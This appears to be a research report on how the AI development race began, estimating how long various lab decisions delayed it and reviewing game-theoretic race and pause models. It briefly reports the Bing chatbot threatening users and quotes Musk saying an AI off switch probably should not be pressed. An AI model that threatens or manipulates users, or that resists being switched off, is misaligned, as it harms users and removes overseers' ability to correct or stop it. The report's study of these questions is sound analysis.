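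OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This gave it a reason to race until the promise was triggered. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI still cited the promise as one way its structure encouraged a good outcome. The principles it published in April 2026 leave the promise out, and Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The charter was still on the company's website that June, so OpenAI's position is unclear.

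Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Moskovitz backed, tried to influence OpenAI from the inside. In March 2017 it announced a grant of $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation said it expected to achieve more through the partnership than through the money. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, including Dario Amodei, advised the foundation, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

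Unlike an outside critic, a director can see a laboratory's plans early and vote against them, but Karnofsky had only one vote. While he was on the board, OpenAI created its profit-making arm, accepted Microsoft's investment and trained GPT-3. The grant was roughly a fifth of what the non-profit raised in donations, but Microsoft's first investment was more than thirty times the size of the grant. The public record does not show what Karnofsky opposed or changed in private, so he may have achieved more than outsiders can see. He left in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to found Anthropic.

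### Keeping quiet, or starting again

Yudkowsky's organisation, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried to avoid speeding up the race. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep its new research private by default, because ideas that help people understand AI may also help them build it sooner. OpenAI also experimented with withholding its work when it released GPT-2 in stages in 2019.

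MIRI did not need anyone's agreement to keep its research secret. But secrecy could slow other laboratories only if they would have used that research, and they were making most of their progress by scaling neural networks, which was not MIRI's approach. At the end of 2020 MIRI reported that the research had largely failed. Secrecy also kept outsiders from checking the work or learning from it.

Anthropic's founders took nearly the opposite course, announcing the company in May 2021 with $124 million from investors led by Tallinn, who had now backed two laboratories partly out of concern about AI's dangers. They said they wanted to make AI systems more reliable and easier to interpret and steer. They also made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

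Anthropic's founders believed that safety researchers needed access to the most capable models, because some problems do not appear in smaller ones. They also hoped that a careful company at the frontier would set standards for others to copy. Neither aim required slowing the race, and the plan added a competitor to it. Critics have since accused Anthropic and several of the earlier efforts of speeding up AI development.

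### Critics with other reasons

Some of the most direct objections to building larger models came from people who were not worried about extinction. In March 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* They pointed out that training used a great deal of energy, and that the people most exposed to climate change were often the least likely to benefit from the models. They added that internet text over-represents some people's views, and that the collections of text used for training had become too large to examine properly. They also warned that a program which produces fluent text without understanding it can easily mislead people.

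Bender, Gebru and their colleagues wanted developers to weigh these costs before building a model. They recommended choosing and documenting the training data instead of collecting everything available, and looking for research directions that did not depend on size. Following this advice would have slowed scaling considerably, because no team could have read and documented the 300 billion fragments of text on which OpenAI trained GPT-3.

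Gebru led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the paper. Late in 2020 Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She objected, and in December she lost her job. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, and in May it presented LaMDA, a large language model designed for conversation.

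These critics rarely worked with the people who feared extinction. Bender and Gebru regarded talk of AGI as hype that distracted from harms already happening, and many in the AI safety community thought those harms minor compared with extinction. Yet both groups had reasons to want slower scaling, and they could have supported the same request, such as a limit on the size of new models, even if their reasons differed.

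### Why almost nobody campaigned for a slowdown

On 22 December 2022, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Katja Grace of AI Impacts published *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She complained that people who feared extinction had dismissed slowing down AI without much thought. They had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence, but thought it unrealistic to ask laboratories to wait. She tentatively guessed that a slowdown was a good idea, but she was not sure. She was describing her own part of a large community, so her account is weaker evidence than a survey would be.

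The blogger Scott Alexander had set out several of the reasons for inaction earlier that year. A slowdown would mainly affect America and the more careful companies, leaving others to take the lead. A worldwide agreement could in theory prevent this, but would be very hard to reach. Campaigning would also antagonise AI researchers, whose goodwill the safety community needed.

Grace had heard many other reasons. Some people thought a delay of a few years was pointless, or that campaigners could never persuade enough people. Others thought regulators understood too little about AI, or that safety researchers would achieve most just before the dangerous systems arrived. She also suspected some less respectable motives. People who hoped AI would greatly extend human life might not want to die a few years too soon to benefit, and people who liked technology might not want to look like Luddites.

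Her most detailed reply is about the fear of losing a race. In an ordinary arms race, each of two players chooses whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. She then adds a 50 per cent chance that if anyone builds, both lose their ten units in a disaster. On average, one player's results are now:

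| | Rival builds | Rival holds off |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −6 | −1 |
| Player holds off | −10 | 0 |

A player loses less by building if the rival builds, but does best by holding off if the rival holds off. So two players who each expect the other to wait have no reason to start building.

The conclusion depends heavily on the chance of disaster. If that chance is p, a player who builds alone can expect

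9 − 20p,

which is more than zero only if p is below 45 per cent. Below that level a player should always build, and above 90 per cent a player should never build. The typical researcher's estimate of about 5 per cent would therefore take the players back to an ordinary arms race. But these payoffs, which Grace admits are made up, count a disaster as no worse than losing everything to a rival. If a player thinks extinction more than 17 times as bad as that, holding off is once again the best reply to a rival that holds off, even at 5 per cent.

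In a more elaborate model, she lets players divide their effort between safety and speed, and assumes that each player gets half the benefit of the other's safety work. In one example, the rival does no safety work. The other player's best choice is still to put everything into safety, even though that leaves no chance of finishing first, because the work makes the likely winner half as safe as it could be. This conclusion holds only if the rival uses the research.

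Her other replies are less mathematical:

- On the difficulty of agreement, she points out that people often avoid something without a treaty. Countries barely pursue human cloning, for example, though to her knowledge they never explicitly agreed not to.
- On goodwill, she argues that many AI researchers are worried too, and that asking them for caution is not a betrayal. People outside the safety community could also do the campaigning.
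- On short delays, she says that even a year gives researchers more time and gives politics a chance to change.
- On ignorant regulators, she replies that badly designed rules usually slow things down, which is all that a slowdown requires.

She also guessed that convincing the ten most relevant laboratory leaders of the danger would produce a decent slowdown. Several of those leaders were already worried and raced anyway, which counts against her guess. OpenAI's founders did not trust whoever would take the lead if they stopped, and a better argument about the danger would not have changed that.

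### The case for having waited

Safety researchers who disagreed with Grace replied that a slowdown might make later progress more abrupt. If governments banned companies from training larger models for five years while chips kept getting cheaper, a company could afford a much bigger jump in size when the ban ended, and nobody would have studied the models in between. Governments could avoid this by restricting chips as well, but that is a much larger demand. The researchers also feared that restrictions would fall on the wrong companies. A law about AGI might bind OpenAI and DeepMind, which said openly that they were building it, but miss a company that described its models as ordinary software tools.

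Yudkowsky doubted that even an agreement among all the leading laboratories would be enough. In a passage Grace quotes, he predicts that two years after the leader becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so, because chips are everywhere and methods keep improving. She is not convinced that the delay would be so short, since regulation and public distaste often slow things down by much more than a year or two. She also thinks that even two years would matter a great deal if researchers were close to making AI safe or governments were starting to pay attention, but much less otherwise.

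Perhaps the best defence of those who kept quiet is that a campaigner in 2018 would have been asking voters to oppose a technology that could not yet hold a conversation. Other campaigns about AI succeeded in those years. Google let a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage lapse after thousands of its employees protested in 2018, and San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019. Both campaigns opposed a particular use by a particular organisation. Opponents of scaling had a similarly specific target from 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, and Bender and Gebru showed that people could object to it without first proving that AGI was near.

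Jobs and money probably mattered too. Many safety researchers worked for the laboratories, and the head of the field's largest funder had spent four years on OpenAI's board. People in that position could reasonably think they would achieve more by staying on good terms with the laboratories, but they also had something to lose by campaigning against them. Musk and Altman had put off their own letter about regulation in 2015. A public letter calling for a pause did not appear until March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4.

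## Whether different decisions would have prevented it

The heads of the laboratories could have slowed down without a public campaign, because they made the important decisions themselves. But even if a decision helped to cause the race, a different decision might have changed little. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876, so people would probably have had telephones at about the same time even if Bell had given up.

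We can test whether a decision mattered by identifying an alternative that the decider could have chosen with the money and knowledge available at the time. We then work out who else would have taken the original step, and when. The alternative would have delayed that step by the time between the actual date and the later one.

The estimates below are of how long different decisions would have delayed the open race of early 2023, when several large companies were visibly hurrying to match one another. The delay to AGI could be much shorter, since companies that start late may spend more to catch up. Some decisions had more effect on how many companies competed than on when the race began.

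### Near-rivals, 2020 to 2022

Language models were already growing quickly before GPT-3. Google's BERT, an early transformer from October 2018, had 340 million adjustable numbers. By February 2020 Microsoft had a model with 17 billion, 50 times as many. Within two years of GPT-3, organisations in at least five countries had built large models of their own:

| Made public | Developer | Model | Adjustable numbers |
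|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Huawei, China | PanGu-α | 200 billion |
| May 2021 | Naver, South Korea | HyperCLOVA | 204 billion |
| May 2021 | Google | LaMDA | 137 billion |
| June 2021 | EleutherAI, volunteers | GPT-J | 6 billion |
| August 2021 | AI21 Labs, Israel | Jurassic-1 | 178 billion |
| September 2021 | Inspur, China | Yuan 1.0 | 245 billion |
| October 2021 | Microsoft and Nvidia | Megatron-Turing | 530 billion |
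| December 2021 | DeepMind, Britain | Gopher | 280 billion |
| May 2022 | Meta | OPT-175B | 175 billion |

A model's size is a poor guide to its quality. Huawei, for example, trained its largest model on only about 40 billion fragments of text, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. Even so, GPT-3 was no longer exceptional by the end of 2021.

Computing was also getting cheaper. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including trial runs and smaller experiments. Two years later Meta spent about $6 million to match it. At that rate, the same project would have cost $1 million by early 2024, and a sceptical manager could have approved it as a routine experiment. Much of the saving came from better chips, which companies would have bought anyway. Some came from software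 and know-how that people published after GPT-3, so without GPT-3 the cost would have fallen more slowly.

However, nearly all the models in the table followed OpenAI's example. Bell and Gray's telephones are good evidence of inevitability because neither man needed to see the other's. EleutherAI's volunteers, by contrast, came together in July 2020 to reproduce GPT-3, and they copied its published training settings instead of searching for their own. Rethink Priorities looked for cases where two groups had independently reached the same result and concluded that such cases played no significant part. It judged that publicity about what GPT-3 could do was the biggest accelerator.

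Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers to build models like GPT-3. According to Rethink Priorities, they hadn't realised how useful such models were or how predictably larger ones would improve. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI described GPT-3. The most careful estimate available of OpenAI's lead is Cottier's. He thinks that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor its scaling laws, another group would have discovered one or the other about six months later, with a 90 per cent chance that the delay would have been between one and 18 months. This is one researcher's judgment after about 500 hours of work and conversations with some 30 experts, and he warns that many of his conclusions rest on argument and intuition.

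The evidence from 2021 shows that the technology was very hard to contain once someone had demonstrated it, but it is much weaker evidence that someone was bound to demonstrate it in 2020, when OpenAI was almost alone in betting heavily on scale.

The change after ChatGPT's release also suggests that decisions mattered, because rivals had already had large language models for a year or more without a similar rush. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release. Microsoft had put $3 billion into OpenAI by 2021 and added $10 billion in 2023, according to Exame's *Nadella chama conselho que demitiu Altman de 'cidade de amadores' em julgamento* (2026). By Stanford University's count, private investment in generative AI grew roughly eightfold in 2023, to about $25 billion.

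But such a large reaction to one free website also suggests that investors and managers were ready to react to something. A good chatbot released by another company six months later might well have had the same effect.

### DeepMind and OpenAI, 2014 and 2015

DeepMind's founders had alternatives to selling to Google. Facebook had also tried to buy the company, and Musk had tried to put together a bid to stop Google from buying it. The founders could also have kept DeepMind independent, but it would probably have been a much smaller laboratory, given the losses that Google's parent company later covered.

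Neither choice would have directly delayed language models much, because DeepMind spent most of the next six years on games and science, and Google had a second laboratory, Google Brain, whose researchers helped invent the transformer. The sale mattered mainly because it frightened Musk and gave Altman his argument for a rival to Google. Without it, they might not have founded OpenAI, but they might equally have founded it out of fear of Google Brain, or of a Facebook that owned DeepMind. The delay could have been anywhere from nothing to two years.

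The founding of OpenAI is more likely than any other decision to have changed when the race began. Musk and Altman could have paid for safety research instead, or gone ahead with their letter on regulation. Without OpenAI there would have been no GPT-2 for others to imitate, no scaling laws paper in January 2020, and no GPT-3 that May.

Google engineers described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020, before GPT-3, but Google kept it and later chatbots from the public. Daniel De Freitas, who had led the project, left with Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors. Their start-up, Character.AI, opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. People like them would probably have started a race without OpenAI, but they would have had less evidence that scale worked and less money from investors, so a delay of at least a year seems likely.

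Falling costs would have limited how long any delay could last. If a sceptical company had stumbled on GPT-3's abilities in early 2024, when the experiment would have cost about $1 million, and had then taken two and a half years to turn them into a popular product, as OpenAI did, the race would have begun in the second half of 2026. That is nearly four years later than it did begin, and it is a generous upper limit, because it assumes that nobody at Google would have been willing to spend more on the idea sooner.

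### Microsoft's money and GPT-3, 2019 and 2020

Microsoft nearly didn't become OpenAI's backer. In January 2018 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked colleagues about the discount OpenAI got on Microsoft's computers, and wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, worried that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff", according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft boss to testify on his role in OpenAI's founding* (2026).

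Eighteen months later Scott had changed his mind. *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), a June 2019 email released as a court exhibit, discusses how far Microsoft had fallen behind. Scott had dismissed OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they were competing at games. When they turned the same computing systems to language, he examined the gap between Google and Microsoft and became "very, very worried". Google had published the design of BERT, but Microsoft needed about six months to train a copy because Microsoft's computers were inadequate. He thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

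*A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) describes the exchange as the start of Microsoft's AI investment. But Nadella replied that the email explained "why I want us to do this", which suggests he already favoured the deal. Microsoft announced the deal less than six weeks later. Its executives hurried because they thought a rival was ahead, which closely fits the definition of racing.

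Microsoft could have declined to invest in OpenAI. OpenAI had raised about $135 million in donations as a charity, and GPT-3's computing alone would have used more than a third of that. Without Microsoft, it would have had to find another large investor, train a smaller model or wait for cheaper chips. Amazon could have afforded to replace Microsoft, but there is little sign that it wanted to. According to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*, Nadella told the court in May 2026 that Microsoft had supported OpenAI "early when many others were not". He had a reason to stress this, because Microsoft was a defendant and wanted the jury to see the deal as an ordinary commercial risk.

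The investment also held back Microsoft, a potential rival to OpenAI. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers at once and had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams, Exame reports. Without the deal, Microsoft would have tried to catch up by itself, but it was so far behind that its work would probably have offset only a small part of OpenAI's loss. A reasonable estimate of the delay is three to 18 months, depending mostly on how soon OpenAI would have found another investor.

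OpenAI next had to decide what to do with GPT-3. It described the model in May 2020 and began selling access to it in June, but it could have kept the results private, as DeepMind did with Gopher for a year. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI had already held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

Silence would have slowed OpenAI's rivals by roughly one to 18 months, by Cottier's estimate, but it would have slowed OpenAI itself much less. The company could still have released a chatbot in 2022, which would have shown everyone what large models could do. Google would have been less prepared to respond, though not helpless, since it had been building chatbots before GPT-3. Staff who changed jobs would also have taken the secret with them. The open race would therefore probably have begun one to 12 months later.

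### Anthropic and ChatGPT, 2021 and 2022

The people who founded Anthropic could have stayed at OpenAI, or set up a safety institute that did not train frontier models. If they had stayed, OpenAI would have kept several of the people who built GPT-3, and might have moved faster. Anthropic also held back its first chatbot, so it did not start the race of 2023. Either choice could therefore have made the race start a few months earlier or later.

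It had a much larger effect on the number of strong competitors. In July 2026 Musk called Anthropic the leader in AI and said that no company had released a model as good as its latest (Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*). Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have one fewer highly capable rival. Some of the investment might have gone to another start-up, but few other groups had as much experience training large models.

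OpenAI could easily have held back ChatGPT in November 2022 and waited for GPT-4, which it had finished training that August and planned to release after further testing. GPT-4 would probably have attracted enormous attention by itself when it came out in March 2023, so the delay might have been as little as about three and a half months. If OpenAI had sold GPT-4 only to businesses, as it had first done with GPT-3, the public might have had to wait for a rival's model. Character.AI already had a popular chatbot, and Meta had put a language model for scientists online two weeks before ChatGPT, though it withdrew the demonstration after three days because the model invented facts. All these companies were very unlikely to hold back for more than about a year.

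Google then had to decide how to respond. It earned more than $160 billion from search advertising in 2022, and Microsoft was about to add a chatbot to its competing search engine. Nadella said in February 2023 that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". Google could have kept Bard in private testing for a few more months, at some risk to its share price. That would have made 2023 calmer, but OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic would have continued, and Google's shareholders would soon have demanded a product.

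### The charge that worried people started the race

People who feared AI were involved in most of these decisions. Critics say they helped start the race in several ways, and did more to cause it than to prevent it.

Hassabis and Shane Legg met the investor Peter Thiel in 2010 through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute had organised, and Thiel's fund became DeepMind's first large backer. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, by interesting people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing, and added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize for it. But few investors would discuss AGI in 2010, so DeepMind might have found the introduction to Thiel hard to replace.

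People worried about AI also funded the companies developing it. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and Tallinn's investments in DeepMind and Anthropic were small compared with later investments. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and prominent effective altruist, provided about $500 million of the $580 million that Anthropic raised in one round. Amazon and Google did not invest billions in Anthropic until 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so Bankman-Fried's money probably let the company grow sooner.

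Their largest contribution may have been the evidence that scaling worked. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the research on scaling laws, later co-founded Anthropic with Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, the lead author on the GPT-3 paper. If Google and DeepMind lacked only this evidence, then people who worried about AI supplied it. Others invented the transformer, though, and Alec Radford's work at OpenAI, which developed the idea of pretraining one to predict text, had no connection to safety research.

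Musk accepts part of the charge against him. According to The News International, he told The Economist in a July 2026 interview that when he backed OpenAI he had not foreseen that Anthropic would split from it and succeed, and that the result was a faster race. The admission deserves some weight, because people rarely volunteer that they caused what they wanted to prevent. However, Musk was a competitor of OpenAI and had just lost a lawsuit against it, and he did not estimate how much OpenAI had sped up the race.

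He also said in the interview that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI", and that one could be sad about it or "join the club", as MyJoyOnline's *'Let's enjoy the ride' says Elon Musk, as AI fears mount* reports. If that were literally true, founding OpenAI would have made little difference, because AI would have accelerated without it. Both statements can be true only if the race was coming anyway and OpenAI brought it forward. Musk has since joined the acceleration himself. He signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause but launched xAI publicly that July, and he now says that even if there were an off switch, people probably shouldn't press it, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Elon Musk, interviu*.

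### Christiano's defence of training from human feedback

The most detailed argument about acceleration concerns one technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions. In RLHF, people compare several of the model's answers and mark which they prefer. A second network learns to predict those preferences, and the developer adjusts the model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards making AI do what people want. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT.

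Christiano defended this work in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers cannot make much progress on harder safety problems until they have tried the basic solutions and seen where those fail. Several more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same methods. He also thought RLHF mattered little to profits at the time, because a developer could get nearly the same result by training a model to imitate good answers written by people. He thought companies would have developed RLHF themselves once they needed it, and guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

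Like the safety researchers who argued against a slowdown, he also feared that delay would make later progress more abrupt. He thought that if researchers avoid making AI useful, people will underestimate it for longer and then increase their spending all at once when they find out what it can do.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT's success was the obvious counterexample. In his view, RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. It let OpenAI stop the model from making the kind of offensive statements that had ruined earlier chatbots. He thought ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He also noted that Anthropic, run by former OpenAI staff, was the only other leading laboratory with its own system for RLHF.

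Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because OpenAI had trained it as a conversational assistant and made it much easier for people to try. He said people had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, but would have noticed by the time GPT-4 came out. He added that, without his own work, John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would still have made something similar. Habryka did not accept Schulman as an independent case, because Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have stopped if somebody had persuaded him that RLHF was speeding up the race.

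They disagreed less once they compared numbers. Habryka put total AI investment at $200–500 billion a year, including what large companies spent internally. An extra $10 billion would be 2 to 5 per cent of that, which Christiano thought might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. He guessed that OpenAI would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks in all if it had not released ChatGPT. Habryka's estimate was nearer 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money would be aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment.

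The result depends heavily on the total assumed for AI investment. Another participant thought that total was too high and guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion on AI in 2023. If that were all AI investment, $10 billion would be 20 per cent of it, and Christiano's one or two weeks would become eight to ten weeks, close to the bottom of Habryka's range. None of these figures was measured, and both Christiano and Habryka thought that having more competitors might matter more than the effect on dates.

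The Bing chatbot is weak evidence about whether imitation would have been good enough, because people disagreed about why it misbehaved. In February 2023 it threatened some users and declared its love for one. Habryka took this as a sign of what happens without RLHF, relying on Gwern Branwen's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Someone else replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in a way that earlier models made without RLHF did not.

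Another critic argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work achieved nothing, and if they would not have, it sped up AI. Christiano replied that doing something earlier, and in a different way, can be valuable even if others would eventually have done it. He is right, but the same reasoning applies to the harm. If he brought the safety benefits forward by a year or two, he may have brought the commercial benefits forward by as much.

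He also conceded that there was a better case that people worried about AI had done harm by helping to train language models in the first place. The evidence about near-rivals suggests he was right. Competitors had several substitutes for RLHF by 2022, but in 2020 hardly anyone else had seen what scaling could do.

### How long each delay might have been

The ranges below are judgments based on the evidence above. They are widest for the earliest decisions, because a change in 2014 leaves more years for other people to do something unexpected. A minus sign means the race might have started earlier.

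The delays overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total. If OpenAI had not been founded, Microsoft could not have invested in it, and GPT-3, Anthropic and ChatGPT would not have existed in the form they took. The range for founding OpenAI therefore already includes most of the delay from the four later decisions.

| Decision | Alternative | Who else might have acted | Delay to the open race | Confidence |
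|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of DeepMind to Google, 2014 | Sell to Facebook, or stay small and independent | Google Brain and Facebook were building laboratories anyway | 0 to 24 months | Very low |
| Founding of OpenAI, 2015 | Pay for safety research or campaign for regulation | Google, or people leaving it | 12 to 48 months | Low |
| Microsoft's investment, 2019 | Decline | Amazon or another large investor | 3 to 18 months | Low |
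| Publication and sale of GPT-3, 2020 | Keep the results private | DeepMind or Google | 1 to 12 months | Moderate |
| Founding of Anthropic, 2021 | Stay at OpenAI, or avoid frontier models | OpenAI and Google were already competing | −3 to 3 months, but one fewer leading competitor | Moderate |
| Release of ChatGPT and Google's reaction, 2022–23 | Wait for GPT-4; keep Bard in testing | Character.AI, Meta or Anthropic | 3 to 12 months | Moderate |

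## What mathematical models and role-play exercises show

Estimates of how long a decision would have delayed the race depend on how rivals would have reacted. Researchers have studied such reactions with mathematical models, which calculate what each competitor would do given its choices and payoffs, and with games in which people play the competitors. Both methods are most useful for finding out what someone would have to believe for racing, or slowing down alone, to make sense. They cannot show what Google or OpenAI would have done.

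### A lead as a safety budget

The best-known model dates from 2013, and Bostrom drew on it in *Superintelligence*. Armstrong and colleagues imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

c − s,

and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI then works as intended with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster that ruins everyone.

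A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". The team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can let it win, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. Or the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − D, which is worth almost exactly s − D. The two options are equally good when

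s − D = s(1 − e), which gives s = D/e.

The leader can choose a safety level as high as D/e, up to the maximum of 1, without giving the follower a reason to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result.

For example, if e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.3, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.6 without giving the follower a reason to overtake. At 0.6, the follower expects a payoff of 0.3 whether it overtakes or not. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's limit falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles from 40 to 80 per cent. If the follower slows down and the lead grows to 0.5, the leader can choose complete safety.

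So it helps if the follower slows down, but a disaster becomes more likely if the lead shrinks for any reason other than the leader taking precautions. Less enmity (e) has the same effect as a longer lead. With a lead of 0.3, the leader can choose complete safety once e falls to 0.3. A promise to share profits might reduce e, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model to study such promises.

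These results depend on a race with one prize and one winner, which poorly describes the market between 2020 and 2023. ChatGPT gave OpenAI an advantage, but its rivals stayed in business, and every company could fix its mistakes in the next version. The model is closer to what OpenAI's founders believed. When Musk wrote that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news, he was expressing something like a high e. The model also treats precautions only as a disadvantage, but training from human feedback made chatbots better behaved and more popular.

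### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the overall risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. The table applies their formulas to teams with the highest enmity (e = 1) and a maximum capability of 2.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
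| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk in every row of the table. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than skimping on safety. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

More surprisingly, the risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about where they stand. A team that doesn't know its position improves its chances only slightly by cutting a precaution, while a team that knows a rival is just ahead can see exactly how much safety it must give up to win. But when enmity is low and ability matters little, the risk can be lower if every team's capability is public than if each team knows only its own.

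*Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) makes a stronger case for openness. A competitor that overestimates its rival may put too much effort into capability and too little into safety. One that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. Musk's advice in 2016 was instead to overestimate competitors, and OpenAI didn't give up when it thought it was far behind.

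### How much time one company can buy

Unilateral restraint means one developer slows down without a matching commitment from its rivals. The net delay is how much later a capability first exists anywhere because of that restraint. The following calculation is this report's own illustration, not a published result.

Suppose that the leader would reach some capability on a certain date and the follower would reach it g months later. If the leader slows down by d months, the capability arrives when the first of them gets there, so the net delay is

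min(d, g),

the smaller of the two numbers. If the follower is seven months behind, a leader that slows down by 12 months delays the capability by only seven.

This treats the follower's date as fixed, but followers often gain from the leader's published methods, model outputs, data and proven ideas. Such a gain is called drafting here, after cyclists who save effort by riding close behind another rider. If the leader slows down, the follower has less to copy. Suppose the follower loses a share k of the leader's delay. It then arrives g + kd months after the leader's original date, and the net delay is

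min(d, g + kd).

If k is 0.5, the follower arrives after 13 months, so the leader still gets there first and the full 12 months count.

| Follower's response to a 12-month slowdown, when it is seven months behind | k | Net delay |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up because it now has a chance to win | −0.25 | 4 months |
| Carries on as before | 0 | 7 months |
| Loses a quarter of the leader's delay | 0.25 | 10 months |
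| Loses half of the leader's delay | 0.5 | 12 months |

When a leader has several followers, the limit depends on the follower that would arrive first, which may be one that copies very little. In 2020 and 2021 most of OpenAI's followers copied GPT-3 quite closely, so k was probably well above zero. It may have fallen once Google and Anthropic had large research programmes of their own. The formula also leaves out safety. If a follower overtakes the leader, the world gets extra months, but the new winner may be more careless.

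Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out the follower's response instead of assuming it. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying, which closes a fixed share of the gap each month. When the leader stops, copying helps less and less as the gap narrows. In its simplest version, with the follower's own research at a constant speed, the follower catches up after

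ln(1 + u)/δ months,

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is the ratio of copying to original research when the leader stops. In Gan's main scenario, where research also speeds up over time, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The simpler formula gives the same answer with g = 6 and k = 0.5. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months.

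However, the 12 months is an assumption that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan calculated from this figure that copying must supply 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. The model therefore assumes strong drafting and shows what follows from it, so it isn't evidence that drafting is strong.

A follower can also overtake a paused leader and still not finish first. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower overtakes it. The leader then restarts and reaches the final milestone first, because the follower has had nobody to copy since it took the lead.

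In the same paper, the estimated chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race at full speed. A 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts this to 29 per cent, almost as low as the 27 per cent for a joint pause. These lower estimates assume that the first country to finish removes the danger posed by the other, for example with some kind of defensive intervention. If it does not, even a joint pause of 24 months leaves the risk at 79 per cent.

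*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that a laboratory can make up some of the time lost to a pause, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. In its scenario, a 12-month pause reduces the risk if it begins before month 12.8 and increases it if it begins later, because the laboratory then spends the pause running a more dangerous model. Both papers describe a future period in which AI systems do much of the research, so their numbers should not be applied to GPT-3, although this reasoning would seem to favour a pause in 2020, when models were at an early stage.

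### Safer technology and frustrated followers

In the 2013 model, a longer lead always makes the leader safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that this does not always hold when competitors can also wait and learn more before using a technology. A follower that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use the dangerous technology unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous than a wide gap. But a hostile follower that is only a little behind may risk using an unsafe version to win. In that case, the danger falls if the follower catches up.

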